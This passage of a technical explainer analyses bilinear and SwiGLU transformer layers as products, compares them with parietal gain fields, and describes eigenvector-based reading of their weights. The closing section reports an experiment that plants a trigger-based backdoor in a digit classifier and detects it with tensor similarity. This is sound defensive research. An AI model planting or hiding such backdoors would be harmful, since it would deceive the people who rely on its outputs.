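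Third, multiplication may happen inside a single cell. Groschner and colleagues found evidence for this in 2022 in fruit fly neurons that detect the direction of motion. One input excites the cell. The other normally holds open channels that let current leak away, and the channels close when that input falls silent. In a simplified version of such a cell, the voltage is g/(1 + g + s), where g is the strength of the excitation and s is the strength of the leak that the second input controls. With g = 0.1 and s = 9, the voltage is 0.01. Either raising g to 1 or lowering s to 0 brings it to 0.09. Doing both brings it to 0.5, about three times the sum of the two separate increases. A single neuron can therefore come close to multiplying, but neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex may not do it in the same way.

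The basis-function theory hardly depends on which mechanism is right. None of them computes an exact product, but Pouget and Sejnowski's first condition requires only that the inputs interact in a way that no sum of separate functions of each input can reproduce. Even a neuron that adds its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total meets this condition.

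## Does a layer of products form a set of basis functions?

Pouget and Sejnowski's two conditions concern functions, so they apply to gated layers as well as to biological neurons. Suppose a bilinear layer reads a residual stream in which one coordinate is the retinal position r and another is the eye position e, both as plain numbers. If w reads r and v reads e, the hidden neuron computes r × e. This product meets the condition that the two signals combine nonlinearly, but it fails the condition that the response be nonlinear in each signal, because at any fixed eye position it is linear in r.

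Some bilinear neurons compute curved functions, such as r² when w and v both read r. But every bilinear neuron is a quadratic function of the stream, and so is any weighted sum of them, so a layer of them can't produce a response that curves and then levels off. The head-centred receptive field that the parietal readout had to produce does level off. It is 1 when r + e is 0°, 0.54 when it is 20° and 0.08 when it is 40°. A parabola that peaks at 1 at 0° and passes through 0.54 at 20° falls to −0.84 at 40°.

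### Counting the products

If x has two coordinates, a bilinear layer can build its outputs from only three products: x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A quadratic form is a weighted sum of such products. With d coordinates, there are d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of different coordinates, or d(d + 1)/2 in all. Shazeer's models had d = 768, which gives 295,296 products.

A complete basis for these quadratic forms would therefore need 295,296 hidden neurons, and the layer would have 680 million weights instead of 4.7 million. The actual layers had 2,048 hidden neurons, so their weighted sums cover at most 2,048 of the 295,296 dimensions, or 0.7%. Later layers receive only the down-projection's output, which reduces the 2,048 activities to 768 numbers, so they can use at most 768 independent quadratic forms from each MLP layer. In the parietal theory, by contrast, each later area has its own weight for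 every neuron.

A bilinear layer with 2,048 neurons could compute any two quadratic forms in 768 variables exactly, because each form is a weighted sum of at most 768 squares. But a layer of this ordinary size contains only a small, learned selection of products and can't provide all the quadratic forms at once, whereas the 121 parietal units provided every pairing of 11 receptive fields with 11 gains.

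### When the inputs are already curved

So far the stream has stored each angle as a plain number. Suppose instead that separate directions in the stream carry 11 bell curves of r and 11 sigmoids of e. A bilinear neuron that reads one bell curve with w and one sigmoid with v is then identical to one of Pouget and Sejnowski's units, and 121 such neurons reproduce their population. The layer only has to multiply, because an earlier stage has computed the curves.

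A transformer can have nonlinear basis functions of a single token's identity from the start. Its first step is to look up a learned vector for each token, and that vector can contain any function of the token's identity.

As a smaller example, suppose the stream contains cos r, sin r, cos e and sin e, with r = 30° and e = 20°. Four bilinear neurons compute the products in the second column, and the other columns give the weights of three readouts.

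| Hidden neuron | Activity | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos r × cos e | 0.814 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sin r × sin e | 0.171 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| sin r × cos e | 0.470 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cos r × sin e | 0.296 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.643** | **0.766** | **0.985** |

By the standard trigonometric identities, readout A is cos(r + e) = cos 50°, readout B is sin(r + e) = sin 50°, and readout C is cos(r − e) = cos 10°. The same four neurons give the sum of the angles or their difference, depending only on the weights. Plain products therefore provide the flexibility that the theory attributes to parietal neurons.

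The function cos(r + e) is too broad for a head-centred receptive field. It is still 0.77 when r + e is 40°, where the target is 0.08. Adding higher frequencies makes it narrower. If the stream also contains the cosines and sines of 2r and 2e through 7r and 7e, 28 products and a constant are enough to match the bell curve to within 2% of its peak.

### Getting one variable back

No weighted sum of the four products equals cos r. If e changes by 180°, cos e and sin e change sign, so all four products and any weighted sum of them do too, but cos r stays the same. Adding squares such as cos² r doesn't help, because any quadratic form has the same value for x and −x, whereas cos r changes sign when the whole vector does.

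Gain-field neurons avoid this difficulty because a gain is never negative. A parietal neuron's average gain over eye positions is positive, so part of its response is a scaled copy of its receptive field. A product with cos e has no such part, because cos e averages to zero over a full turn.

A transformer has two ways to keep the single variable. One is the skip connection: the layer adds its output to the stream and doesn't overwrite it, so cos r is still there for later layers. The other is a constant. If some coordinate of the stream always equals 1, a neuron can multiply cos r by it. Bias terms have the same effect:

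(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls the parts on the right the interaction, linear and constant terms. With all three, the readouts can include any polynomial up to the second degree. The linear and constant terms raise the count only from 295,296 to 296,065, but they add the functions that the products alone can't provide.

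Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out the biases did no harm in most of their experiments. The exception was a toy task in which a network had to decide whether an image of a handwritten digit resembled one particular "1" or its photographic negative. This task requires a similarity threshold, which the network without biases approximated with quadratic patterns that failed to generalise. Pearce and colleagues also warn that training often fails to use biases when they are available.

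*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for GLU layers in general. A GLU layer can return its input unchanged if it has as many hidden neurons as the stream has coordinates and its gate function isn't zero everywhere. This works because a neuron whose gate stays at a fixed non-zero value outputs a multiple of v·x.

### Stacking layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies the quadratic outputs of the first, which gives polynomials of degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree. (Real models normalise the stream before each layer, dividing by a measure of its length, so their outputs aren't exactly polynomials.)

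In the angle example, each layer can double the highest frequency. The first layer produces the cosine and sine of r + e. The second can produce the cosine and sine of 2(r + e), using identities such as cos²x − sin²x = cos 2x. The third reaches 4(r + e) and the fourth 8(r + e), while skip connections preserve the lower frequencies. Four layers of products could therefore build the narrow bell curve from the original four numbers.

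Ben-Shaul, Galanti and Dekel (2023), in *Exploring the Approximation Capabilities of Multiplicative Neural Networks for Smooth Functions*, analysed deep networks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication. Each neuron adds a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, one product of two of those outputs, and a constant. For functions with a limited range of frequencies, they proved that such a network can reach any error ε with a depth proportional to log(1/ε). The best earlier construction for ReLU networks used a depth proportional to log²(1/ε). If the permitted error falls from a tenth to a thousandth, the depth triples for the multiplicative network and grows ninefold for the ReLU network. Both depths are upper limits, so they don't prove that ReLU networks need the extra layers. The result shows that products can replace the usual nonlinear functions, given enough layers and the linear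 and constant terms.

### What the Swish function changes

Since Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), a SwiGLU neuron is a bilinear neuron with a soft switch attached:

h = sigmoid(w·x) × (w·x)(v·x)

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) interprets the switch as an uncertain threshold. If the threshold is drawn at random from the bell-shaped logistic distribution, sigmoid(z) is the probability that z exceeds it. The rectifier is the special case in which the threshold is always zero. Switching also appears to matter in ordinary MLP layers. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) argues that GPT-2's neurons, which have no second factor, pass or block a signal in a nearly all-or-nothing way.

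Because of the switch, the neuron responds differently to x and −x, so SwiGLU readouts aren't limited to quadratic forms.

They can also level off, which no quadratic can. Let v read a constant 1, so that each neuron consists only of its gate, and use the rectifier as the gate function to keep the arithmetic simple. Writing s for r + e, take three neurons and this readout:

[max(0, s + 40) − 2 max(0, s) + max(0, s − 40)]/40

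The result is 1 when s is 0°, 0.5 when it is 20°, and 0 from 40° onwards, close to the target values of 1, 0.54 and 0.08. Here r and e are plain numbers, so the stream doesn't have to contain bell curves. Ordinary MLP layers approximate functions in the same way, and with enough neurons they can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. A gated layer can too if one of its inputs is constant.

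The example uses the constant to remove the second factor and to move two of the thresholds to −40° and 40°. Without biases or a constant, every gate would switch at zero, and doubling r and e would always quadruple the output of a ReGLU layer. Such a layer couldn't match the target, which is 1 both at r = 20°, e = −20° and at r = 40°, e = −40°.

In small models, the nonlinear gate makes only a modest difference to the loss. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the final loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted a trained SwiGLU model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear one by replacing the switch with sigmoid(βz) and gradually lowering β from 1 to 0, which fixes the switch at one half. After 400 million tokens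 of further training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change, and the difference was still shrinking.

### A constant that the model makes for itself

Shazeer left out the biases, and the gates of Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama have none either. In September 2026, Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, reported that trained transformers supply the missing constant themselves. Averaged over ordinary text, the residual stream isn't zero but has a substantial component in one direction. Let m be the average of the normalised stream at some layer, and let δ be the part that varies from token to token. Then

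w·x = w·m + w·δ

and the fixed number w·m acts as a bias.

Tuomi did most of the experiments on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with ungated GELU neurons. Phi-2 has explicit biases, but in its middle layers w·m was typically about 50 times as large as the bias. It was also negative for most neurons, which keeps them off unless the current token turns them on. At one layer, removing the stream's component in the average direction increased the share of strongly active neurons about ninefold, from 1%. Removing an equally large component in a random direction had almost no effect. Moving the component from the average direction to a random one raised that share nearly as much as removing it, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

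Qwen2.5-1.5B is the more relevant case, because it uses SwiGLU and its gates have no bias. Removing the component from this model increased the share of gates with a positive input by 30 percentage points, and doubling it reduced the share by 8 points. TinyLlama's gates also had negative resting values, though much smaller ones, and Tuomi didn't test removal on that model. In a scan of eight models, only the two from the OPT family lacked the effect. Their normalisation step has its own bias, which cancels the average almost exactly.

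The constant stays the same only across ordinary text. In Phi-2, the average direction for new prose was nearly identical to the original one (a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). The cosine was 0.76 to 0.84 for code and close to zero for a single repeated token.

These results show that a bias-free gate can have a threshold other than zero, but not that the second factor, v·x, contains a constant term, which the three-neuron example also needed. Tuomi mentions a separate analysis that found that the constant acts on the gate in gated layers. The thresholds also don't resemble those of the parietal model. The "hinge" version of that model needed thresholds spread over the whole range of eye positions, while in Phi-2 w·m is a nearly fixed fraction of the length of w, which would bunch the thresholds together. On this evidence, the constant's main effect is to keep most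 neurons inactive most of the time. It may do little to divide up the range of any one variable.

### How the layer differs from a population of gain fields

Even when the algebra matches, a gated layer can form products that a population of gain fields doesn't, because both factors of a gated neuron depend on the same vector. If that vector contains 11 functions of r and 11 of e, there are 253 possible products. Only 121 of them pair a function of r with a function of e, as every unit in the parietal model does. The other 132 multiply two functions of the same signal or square a single function. The weight vectors can also spread over all 22 directions, so one neuron can combine many products.

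Higher activity in a parietal neuron always means more drive, more gain or both. In a bilinear neuron, however, two negative factors give the same output as two positive ones, so you can't tell from its activity alone which pair produced it. SwiGLU is closer to biology in one respect, because Swish never falls below −0.28 and the gate therefore behaves almost like a gain, but v·x can still have either sign.

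The largest difference is in learning. In the parietal theory, the basis functions can form without regard to the task, and only the readout weights have to suit it. In a language model, training adjusts w, v and the output vector u of every neuron together to improve the same predictions. Zipser and Andersen's network was trained in much the same way.

Joint learning lets the layer use its 2,048 neurons for products that help and ignore the rest of the 295,296. But it loses the guarantee, which a complete set provides, that any new readout is available in advance. A readout that wasn't needed during training may not be available from a learned selection, though the selection could still be broad because predicting text is such a broad task.

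### Why do products help?

In *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, Queiruga (2026) uses basis functions to explain the success of gated layers. In a layer with a single input x and rectifier gates with biases, each gate opens at some value of x, so n neurons divide the range of x into about n pieces of width 1/n. The output on each piece is a straight line in a ReLU layer and a parabola in a ReGLU layer, because an open ReGLU gate multiplies one linear function of x by another.

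Parabolas follow a smooth curve more closely than straight lines do. A straight line can match the curve's height and slope but not its bend, so its error is proportional to the square of the piece's width. A parabola can also match the bend, so its error is proportional to the cube. Doubling the number of neurons halves the width of each piece, which divides the error by four in a ReLU layer and by eight in a ReGLU layer. Queiruga tested this by fitting 1/(1 + cos² πx) with networks of 1 to 50 neurons. The error fell as the number of parameters to the power −2.18 for ReLU and −3.12 for ReGLU, close to the predicted −2 and −3.

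With more inputs, the advantage gets smaller:

| Problem | Inputs | ReLU exponent | ReGLU exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + cos² πx) | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 |
| sin 4x × sin 4y | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 |
| Friedman 1 (synthetic) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The first row uses the number of neurons instead of parameters, which changes the exponents slightly. The exponents are roughly inversely proportional to the number of inputs. If that continued to 768 inputs, doubling the layer's size would reduce the error by about 0.2% with ReLU and 0.3% with ReGLU. The functions a language model needs may depend on far fewer than 768 directions, which would make ReGLU's advantage larger. Queiruga acknowledges that the effect may not dominate in large models, and that the functions these models compute may not be smooth enough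 to benefit.

The plain bilinear layer is a problem for this explanation. With one input, its output is a single parabola however many neurons it has, because it has no gates that open and close to divide the input range into pieces. Yet in Shazeer's experiments it achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Stacking layers could explain this, since the polynomial's degree grows with depth, but that explanation doesn't involve pieces.

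*Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that SwiGLU succeeds mainly because of its x² term. It compares "second-order" layers such as SwiGLU, whose gate grows with its input, with "first-order" layers such as the original GLU, whose gate levels off. Once the gate levels off, the neuron is linear in x and has no x² term. First-order layers normally perform worse, as Shazeer also found, but they performed about as well as second-order layers when their gates could range beyond the usual limits of 0 and 1.

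The other explanation is that gated layers learn faster. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* analyses very wide two-layer networks, whose training depends on a table with one entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry measures how much a weight update for one example changes the output for the other. If the entries for different examples are large, the examples interfere with each other and some parts of the error shrink very slowly. The condition number, the table's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures this slowdown, and the number of training steps needed grows in proportion to it.

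Adding a gate multiplies each entry in the table by the overlap of its two inputs, (xᵢ·xⱼ)/d. For typical random inputs, the overlap is about 1 between an input and itself and close to 0 between different inputs, so the gate reduces interference. Suppose the table for two examples has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so its condition number is 3. If the inputs overlap by 0.2, the gate reduces the 0.5 to 0.1 and the condition number to 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. For n random inputs with d coordinates, the condition number grows in proportion to n/d with ReLU but only n/d² with ReGLU.

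The theory also predicts that the ReLU network will lead early in training and that the ReGLU network will then overtake it. This happened in two-layer networks trained on random data and on handwritten digits. The condition number also fell in GPT-2 and in an image transformer. At the same training loss, models with and without gates had almost the same gap between performance on training data and on new data, so gating seems to help models fit the training data rather than generalise from it.

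This explanation covers the bilinear layer more naturally than Queiruga's does, because the extra factor of input overlap doesn't depend on the gate function. The theorem, however, is about ReGLU. The explanation also assumes networks so wide that each weight barely moves from its random starting value, so we can't use it to predict what the hidden neurons come to represent or whether they resemble gain fields.

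Shazeer's results offer a rough test of whether products only speed up training or also let a layer of a given size fit more functions. If they only speed up training, the ReLU model should eventually catch up. SwiGLU's lead over ReLU fell from 0.053 after 65,536 steps to 0.041 after 524,288, and the bilinear layer's lead fell from 0.037 to 0.029, so eight times as much training removed only about a fifth of each lead. This is weak evidence because there was only one long run for each type of layer, but it suggests that faster learning isn't the whole explanation.

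## How is a bilinear layer read from its weights, and what has that shown?

Researchers usually study an MLP layer by running text through the model and recording the neurons' activations. This shows how the layer behaves on that text, but it may behave differently on other text. With a bilinear layer, researchers can also work without text by analysing the table of pairwise interactions that its weights form.

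Sharkey (2023) set out the algebra in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, hoping it would let researchers understand how a layer constructs its features without listing every one. Pearce and colleagues then developed it into a working method and tried it on image classifiers and small language models.

### From neurons to a table of interactions

Multiplying out (w·x)(v·x) gives one term for every pair of input coordinates, and the term for xᵢxⱼ has the weight wᵢvⱼ. The neuron used earlier to compare gate functions had w = (1, 1, 1) and v = (2, 1, 1), so its weights are:

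| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **x₂** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **x₃** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron's activity is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the two coordinates that label it. For x = (1, 2, −1) the sum is 6, as before. In matrix notation, the table is w vᵀ and the activity is xᵀ(w vᵀ)x. Pearce and colleagues call the table an interaction matrix.

Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, only the sum of their two entries in the table matters, here 1 + 2 = 3. We can replace both entries with their average, 1.5, and do the same for every other pair. The new matrix is symmetric and gives the same activity as the original for every input. This removes the antisymmetric part of the matrix, in which the two entries for each pair are negatives of each other, so their contributions always cancel.

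A layer with 2,048 hidden neurons has 2,048 of these matrices. Stacked, they form a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with one index for the neuron and two for the inputs. At the size of Shazeer's models, the block would have 2,048 × 768 × 768 entries, or about 1.2 billion. The 3.1 million weights in the w's and v's determine all of them, so nobody has to store the block.

Since later layers receive only the down-projection's output, the next step is to choose a direction t in the residual stream, such as the one that raises the model's score for a particular next word. If neuron a has output vector uₐ, each unit of its activity moves the stream along t by cₐ = t·uₐ. The layer's total output along t is then

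xᵀQx, with Q = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + c₃w₃v₃ᵀ + …

This has the same form as Pouget and Sejnowski's readout. Changing t changes the c's but not the neurons' matrices. Nobody knows the c's in the parietal cortex, but we can read them from the bilinear layer's weights and use them to combine all 2,048 neurons' matrices into one 768 × 768 matrix.

### From the table to a sum of squares

A symmetric matrix of that size has 295,296 distinct entries, too many to inspect. Pearce and colleagues simplify it with its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or reverses but doesn't turn, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. A symmetric d × d matrix always has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Calling them p₁, p₂ and so on, and giving each a length of 1, we can rewrite the output as

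xᵀQx = λ₁(p₁·x)² + λ₂(p₂·x)² + λ₃(p₃·x)² + …

The formula no longer contains products of different inputs. Each eigenvector contributes a squared term, which raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative. The formula is exact when it includes every term. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a researcher can keep only their terms, which gives the closest possible approximation to Q with that number of terms.

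The smallest useful example is a neuron that computes x₁x₂. It has w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so its matrix has a single 1, in the row for x₁ and the column for x₂. Averaging turns this into ½ in each of the two off-diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere. The matrix swaps the two coordinates of a vector and halves them. It therefore turns (1, 1) into (½, ½), so the eigenvalue is ½, and (1, −1) into (−½, ½), so the eigenvalue is −½. Scaling both eigenvectors to length 1 gives

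x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

The product is a difference of two squares.

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive square | Negative square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Either input alone contributes equally to both squares, and the contributions cancel. When both inputs are 1, only the positive square remains. The neuron is therefore an AND gate for inputs that are 0 or 1, as the signs of its two eigenvalues show.

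A bilinear neuron with weight vectors w and v has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, (w·v + |w||v|)/2 and (w·v − |w||v|)/2, where |w| is the length of w. If w and v are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal and opposite, as for x₁x₂. If they point the same way, the second eigenvalue is zero and the neuron's output is a multiple of a single square. The neuron in the first table is close to this single-square case, with eigenvalues of 4.12 and −0.12.

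The rule also works backwards. Since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), one positive and one negative square always combine into a single product. If w carried a stimulus and v carried a gain, one eigenvector would be a sum of the two and the other a difference. A researcher looking for a gain field should therefore look for a pair of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs, then factor the pair into a product.

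### Choosing directions

The method described so far needs known output directions. In an image classifier these are easy to find, because the last layer has one vector for each class. Inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues take them from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

With one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, they can skip the eigenvectors and rewrite the tensor so that each entry measures how much a pair of input features contributes to one output feature. Their main dictionaries have 2,048 features for a stream of 512 coordinates, and 30 features are active at a time. The input features form about 2.1 million possible pairs, counting each feature's pair with itself, but only 465 can contribute at any one token. This sparsity makes the interactions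 practical to study, though the method ignores any part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

If no output directions are known, a higher-order singular value decomposition can find some from the tensor. It flattens the two input indices into one, which turns the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output coordinate and a column for each pair of inputs. An ordinary singular value decomposition of this matrix then gives output directions in order of importance, each with its own interaction matrix, which can be split into eigenvectors as before.

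In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. The second most important direction depended on the slant of the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions easier to interpret than the directions for individual digits, but they expect the technique to be more useful with many classes.

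### Reading a digit classifier

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The model had a single bilinear layer between an embedding and a classification layer. Each eigenvector can be projected back onto the pixels and viewed as an image.

For MNIST, the strongest positive eigenvector of each digit resembled either the whole digit or a stroke typical of it. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two responded to the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors marked evidence against a digit. One for the digit 5 was an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. For clothing, eigenvectors responded to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

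Negative eigenvectors can determine the classification. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors suppressed the score for 5 the least.

These images are worth interpreting because different training runs produce similar ones. The top eigenvectors of models of the same size, trained from different starting points, had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and the similarity was higher for larger models. Pearce and colleagues also report that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In an earlier account of the method, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that keeping ten per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. When they compared a model with 300 coordinates to one with 30, the best-matching eigenvectors still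 had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6.

How readable the eigenvectors are depends partly on how the layer was trained, though the decomposition is exact either way. Without added noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where ink rarely appears. This is a sign of overfitting, in which the model memorises peculiarities of a few training images. Adding random noise to the inputs removed most of it. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors. Dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting, hardly changed them.

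Pearce and colleagues tested whether the readable eigenvectors reflect what the model does by using them to attack the classifier. They took the top ten positive eigenvectors and, for each one, computed a mask that overlaps with it and with none of the other nine. Adding a mask made from an eigenvector for 3 to an image of another digit should push the model towards classifying it as a 3. The masks reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, and the errors shifted towards the intended digit. Another set of masks changed only pixels at the edge of the image, exploiting the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors of a model trained without noise. Building the masks required neither training nor running the model.

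Pearce and colleagues also tested the decomposition on a problem with a known answer, the toy task about one particular "1" and its photographic negative. It gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity to the target. Other researchers had already worked out how a conventional network did this task, but they had needed the training data and a hint. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because the eigenvector method can't be applied to the conventional network and Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one instead.

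The decomposition can also pass through more than one bilinear layer. Each second-layer eigenvector serves as an output direction for the first layer, and so has its own set of first-layer eigenvectors. In a two-layer digit model, Pearce and colleagues found that each digit usually had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For 6, the positive branch contained sharp strokes specific to a 6, and the negative branch contained vague 6-like shapes. They suggest that the model uses the two together to reject other digits that look like a 6. But the number of first-layer eigenvectors multiplies with every layer. With 300 coordinates, two layers give 90,000 per digit, so this method is impractical for deep networks.

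### A negation circuit

The language experiments used the six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. In layer 4, Pearce and colleagues found two SAE features that are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two features' directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.975.

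The researchers call the first the not-good feature. Its largest interactions pair an input feature for negative sentiment with an input feature for negation. Each kind of feature has almost no interaction with itself, so neither can activate the output alone. When both are present, the layer raises the score of positive words. In effect, it computes "negative sentiment AND negation", as the product x₁x₂ computes an AND.

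The eigenvalues have the same pattern. Two of them, 0.62 and −0.66, are much larger than the rest. A sentiment feature alone overlaps about equally with the two eigenvectors, and their contributions nearly cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive one. With a and b for the two projections, the pair also factors into one product:

0.62a² − 0.66b² ≈ (0.79a + 0.81b)(0.79a − 0.81b)

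One hidden neuron could therefore compute this approximation, even though the layer may spread the work over many.

The approximation from these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, explaining 44% of the variance, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active, explaining 58%. It captures the main pattern but leaves much of the detail unexplained. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand. They did not test it with an intervention like the image masks, so the evidence that the model uses it this way comes from the weights and the correlation.

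### How many squares does a feature need?

To see whether the negation circuit was unusual, the researchers tested SAE output features in three bilinear language models, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through each. One was the story model. The other two were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages; one had 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 335 million.

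They approximated each feature with its top eigenvectors and correlated the result with the feature's real activation, using only inputs where the feature was active. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily as they added more. With two, most features were above 0.75, even though the story model's interaction matrices could have had up to 512 important eigenvectors. Using only active inputs raises these correlations, because when a feature is inactive, small contributions from many eigenvectors dominate and the correlation is generally lower.

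The result also depends on how long the SAE is trained. For the largest model, the researchers trained five SAEs with bigger dictionaries, each for twice as long as the last, and measured the average correlation with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time of SAE | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
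| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The language model and its weights are the same in every row. The SAEs have almost the same reconstruction error, yet the average correlation more than triples. Longer training may bring the SAE's features closer to directions that the layer computes simply, which would explain the increase. The claim that this layer's outputs need only a few squares is about the layer and the SAE together, because a briefly trained SAE would have led to the opposite conclusion.

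The dependence on SAEs also weakens the claim that the method works from weights alone. The eigenvectors come from the weights, but in a deep language model the output direction comes from an SAE trained on the model's activations on a dataset. If the SAE misses a feature because it was rare in that dataset, the feature's interaction matrix won't be examined.

### When eigenvectors mix things up

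Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix must be perpendicular, but a model's features needn't be, so the eigenvectors can differ from the features even though they reproduce the output exactly. For example, if an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where the features a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) are 53° apart, neither eigenvector is a feature. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, 1.6, is proportional to a + b and lies halfway between the features. The other, with eigenvalue 0.4, is proportional to their difference, a − b.

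Squaring also makes an eigenvector respond equally to a pattern and its negative, so one eigenvector can represent two unrelated things with opposite signs. In the 2024 digit model, one eigenvector for the digit 1 had different slants in its positive and negative parts. Pearce and colleagues expect such mixtures to be more common in language models, where any one input contains only a few of the possible features. Two patterns that never occur together can share an eigenvector without interfering.

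The four angle neurons from the previous section show a third difficulty. Their readouts gave cos(r + e), sin(r + e) and cos(r − e). All three interaction matrices have the same eigenvalues: ½, ½, −½ and −½. The eigenvalues alone therefore can't tell a sum of angles from a difference. And because each value occurs twice, the eigenvectors aren't unique. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane they share will do, and a computer will return an arbitrary pair. One valid choice for the first readout is

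cos(r + e) = ¼[(cos r + cos e)² + (sin r − sin e)² − (cos r − cos e)² − (sin r + sin e)²]

This is correct but less informative than the original two products, cos r × cos e and −sin r × sin e. Here the hidden neurons are easier to understand than the eigenvectors. That usually won't be true in a trained layer, but eigenvectors don't always explain a layer better than neurons do.

Pearce and colleagues recognise that perpendicular eigenvectors may be hard to interpret when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest applying sparse dictionary methods to the tensor itself, so that the directions needn't be perpendicular.

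### Comparing whole networks

Tensors can show whether two bilinear networks compute the same function, even if we can't name the networks' parts. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work, because different weights can give identical results. Swapping w and v doesn't change a neuron's output, and neither does doubling w and halving v. One network could also compute x₁x₂ with a single neuron, while another could use two neurons, one for each square in the product's decomposition. These networks would have identical symmetric interaction matrices even though their weights would look unrelated.

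Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turned this into a measure called tensor similarity, which makes each network's tensor symmetric and takes the cosine between the two. Because each polynomial corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor, the cosine equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scale factor. The full tensor of a deep network would be enormous, but the cosine can be computed layer by layer without constructing it.

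The version used in the experiments equals the similarity between the two networks' outputs, averaged over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. For example, the matrices for x₁² and x₂² have no nonzero entries in common, so their plain cosine similarity is 0. With the average over normal inputs, it is 1/3, because neither output is ever negative and so the two partly agree.

The method works beyond MLP layers only if the network consists entirely of sums and products, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also replace the usual attention formula with a product of two simpler attention patterns.

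Their most informative experiment concerned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. They trained a one-layer bilinear network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The network then answered 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

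The researchers compared saved copies of the network from before and after the attack. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within each group. A larger difference means the measure separates the groups more clearly.

| What was compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
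| Tensors, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensors, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

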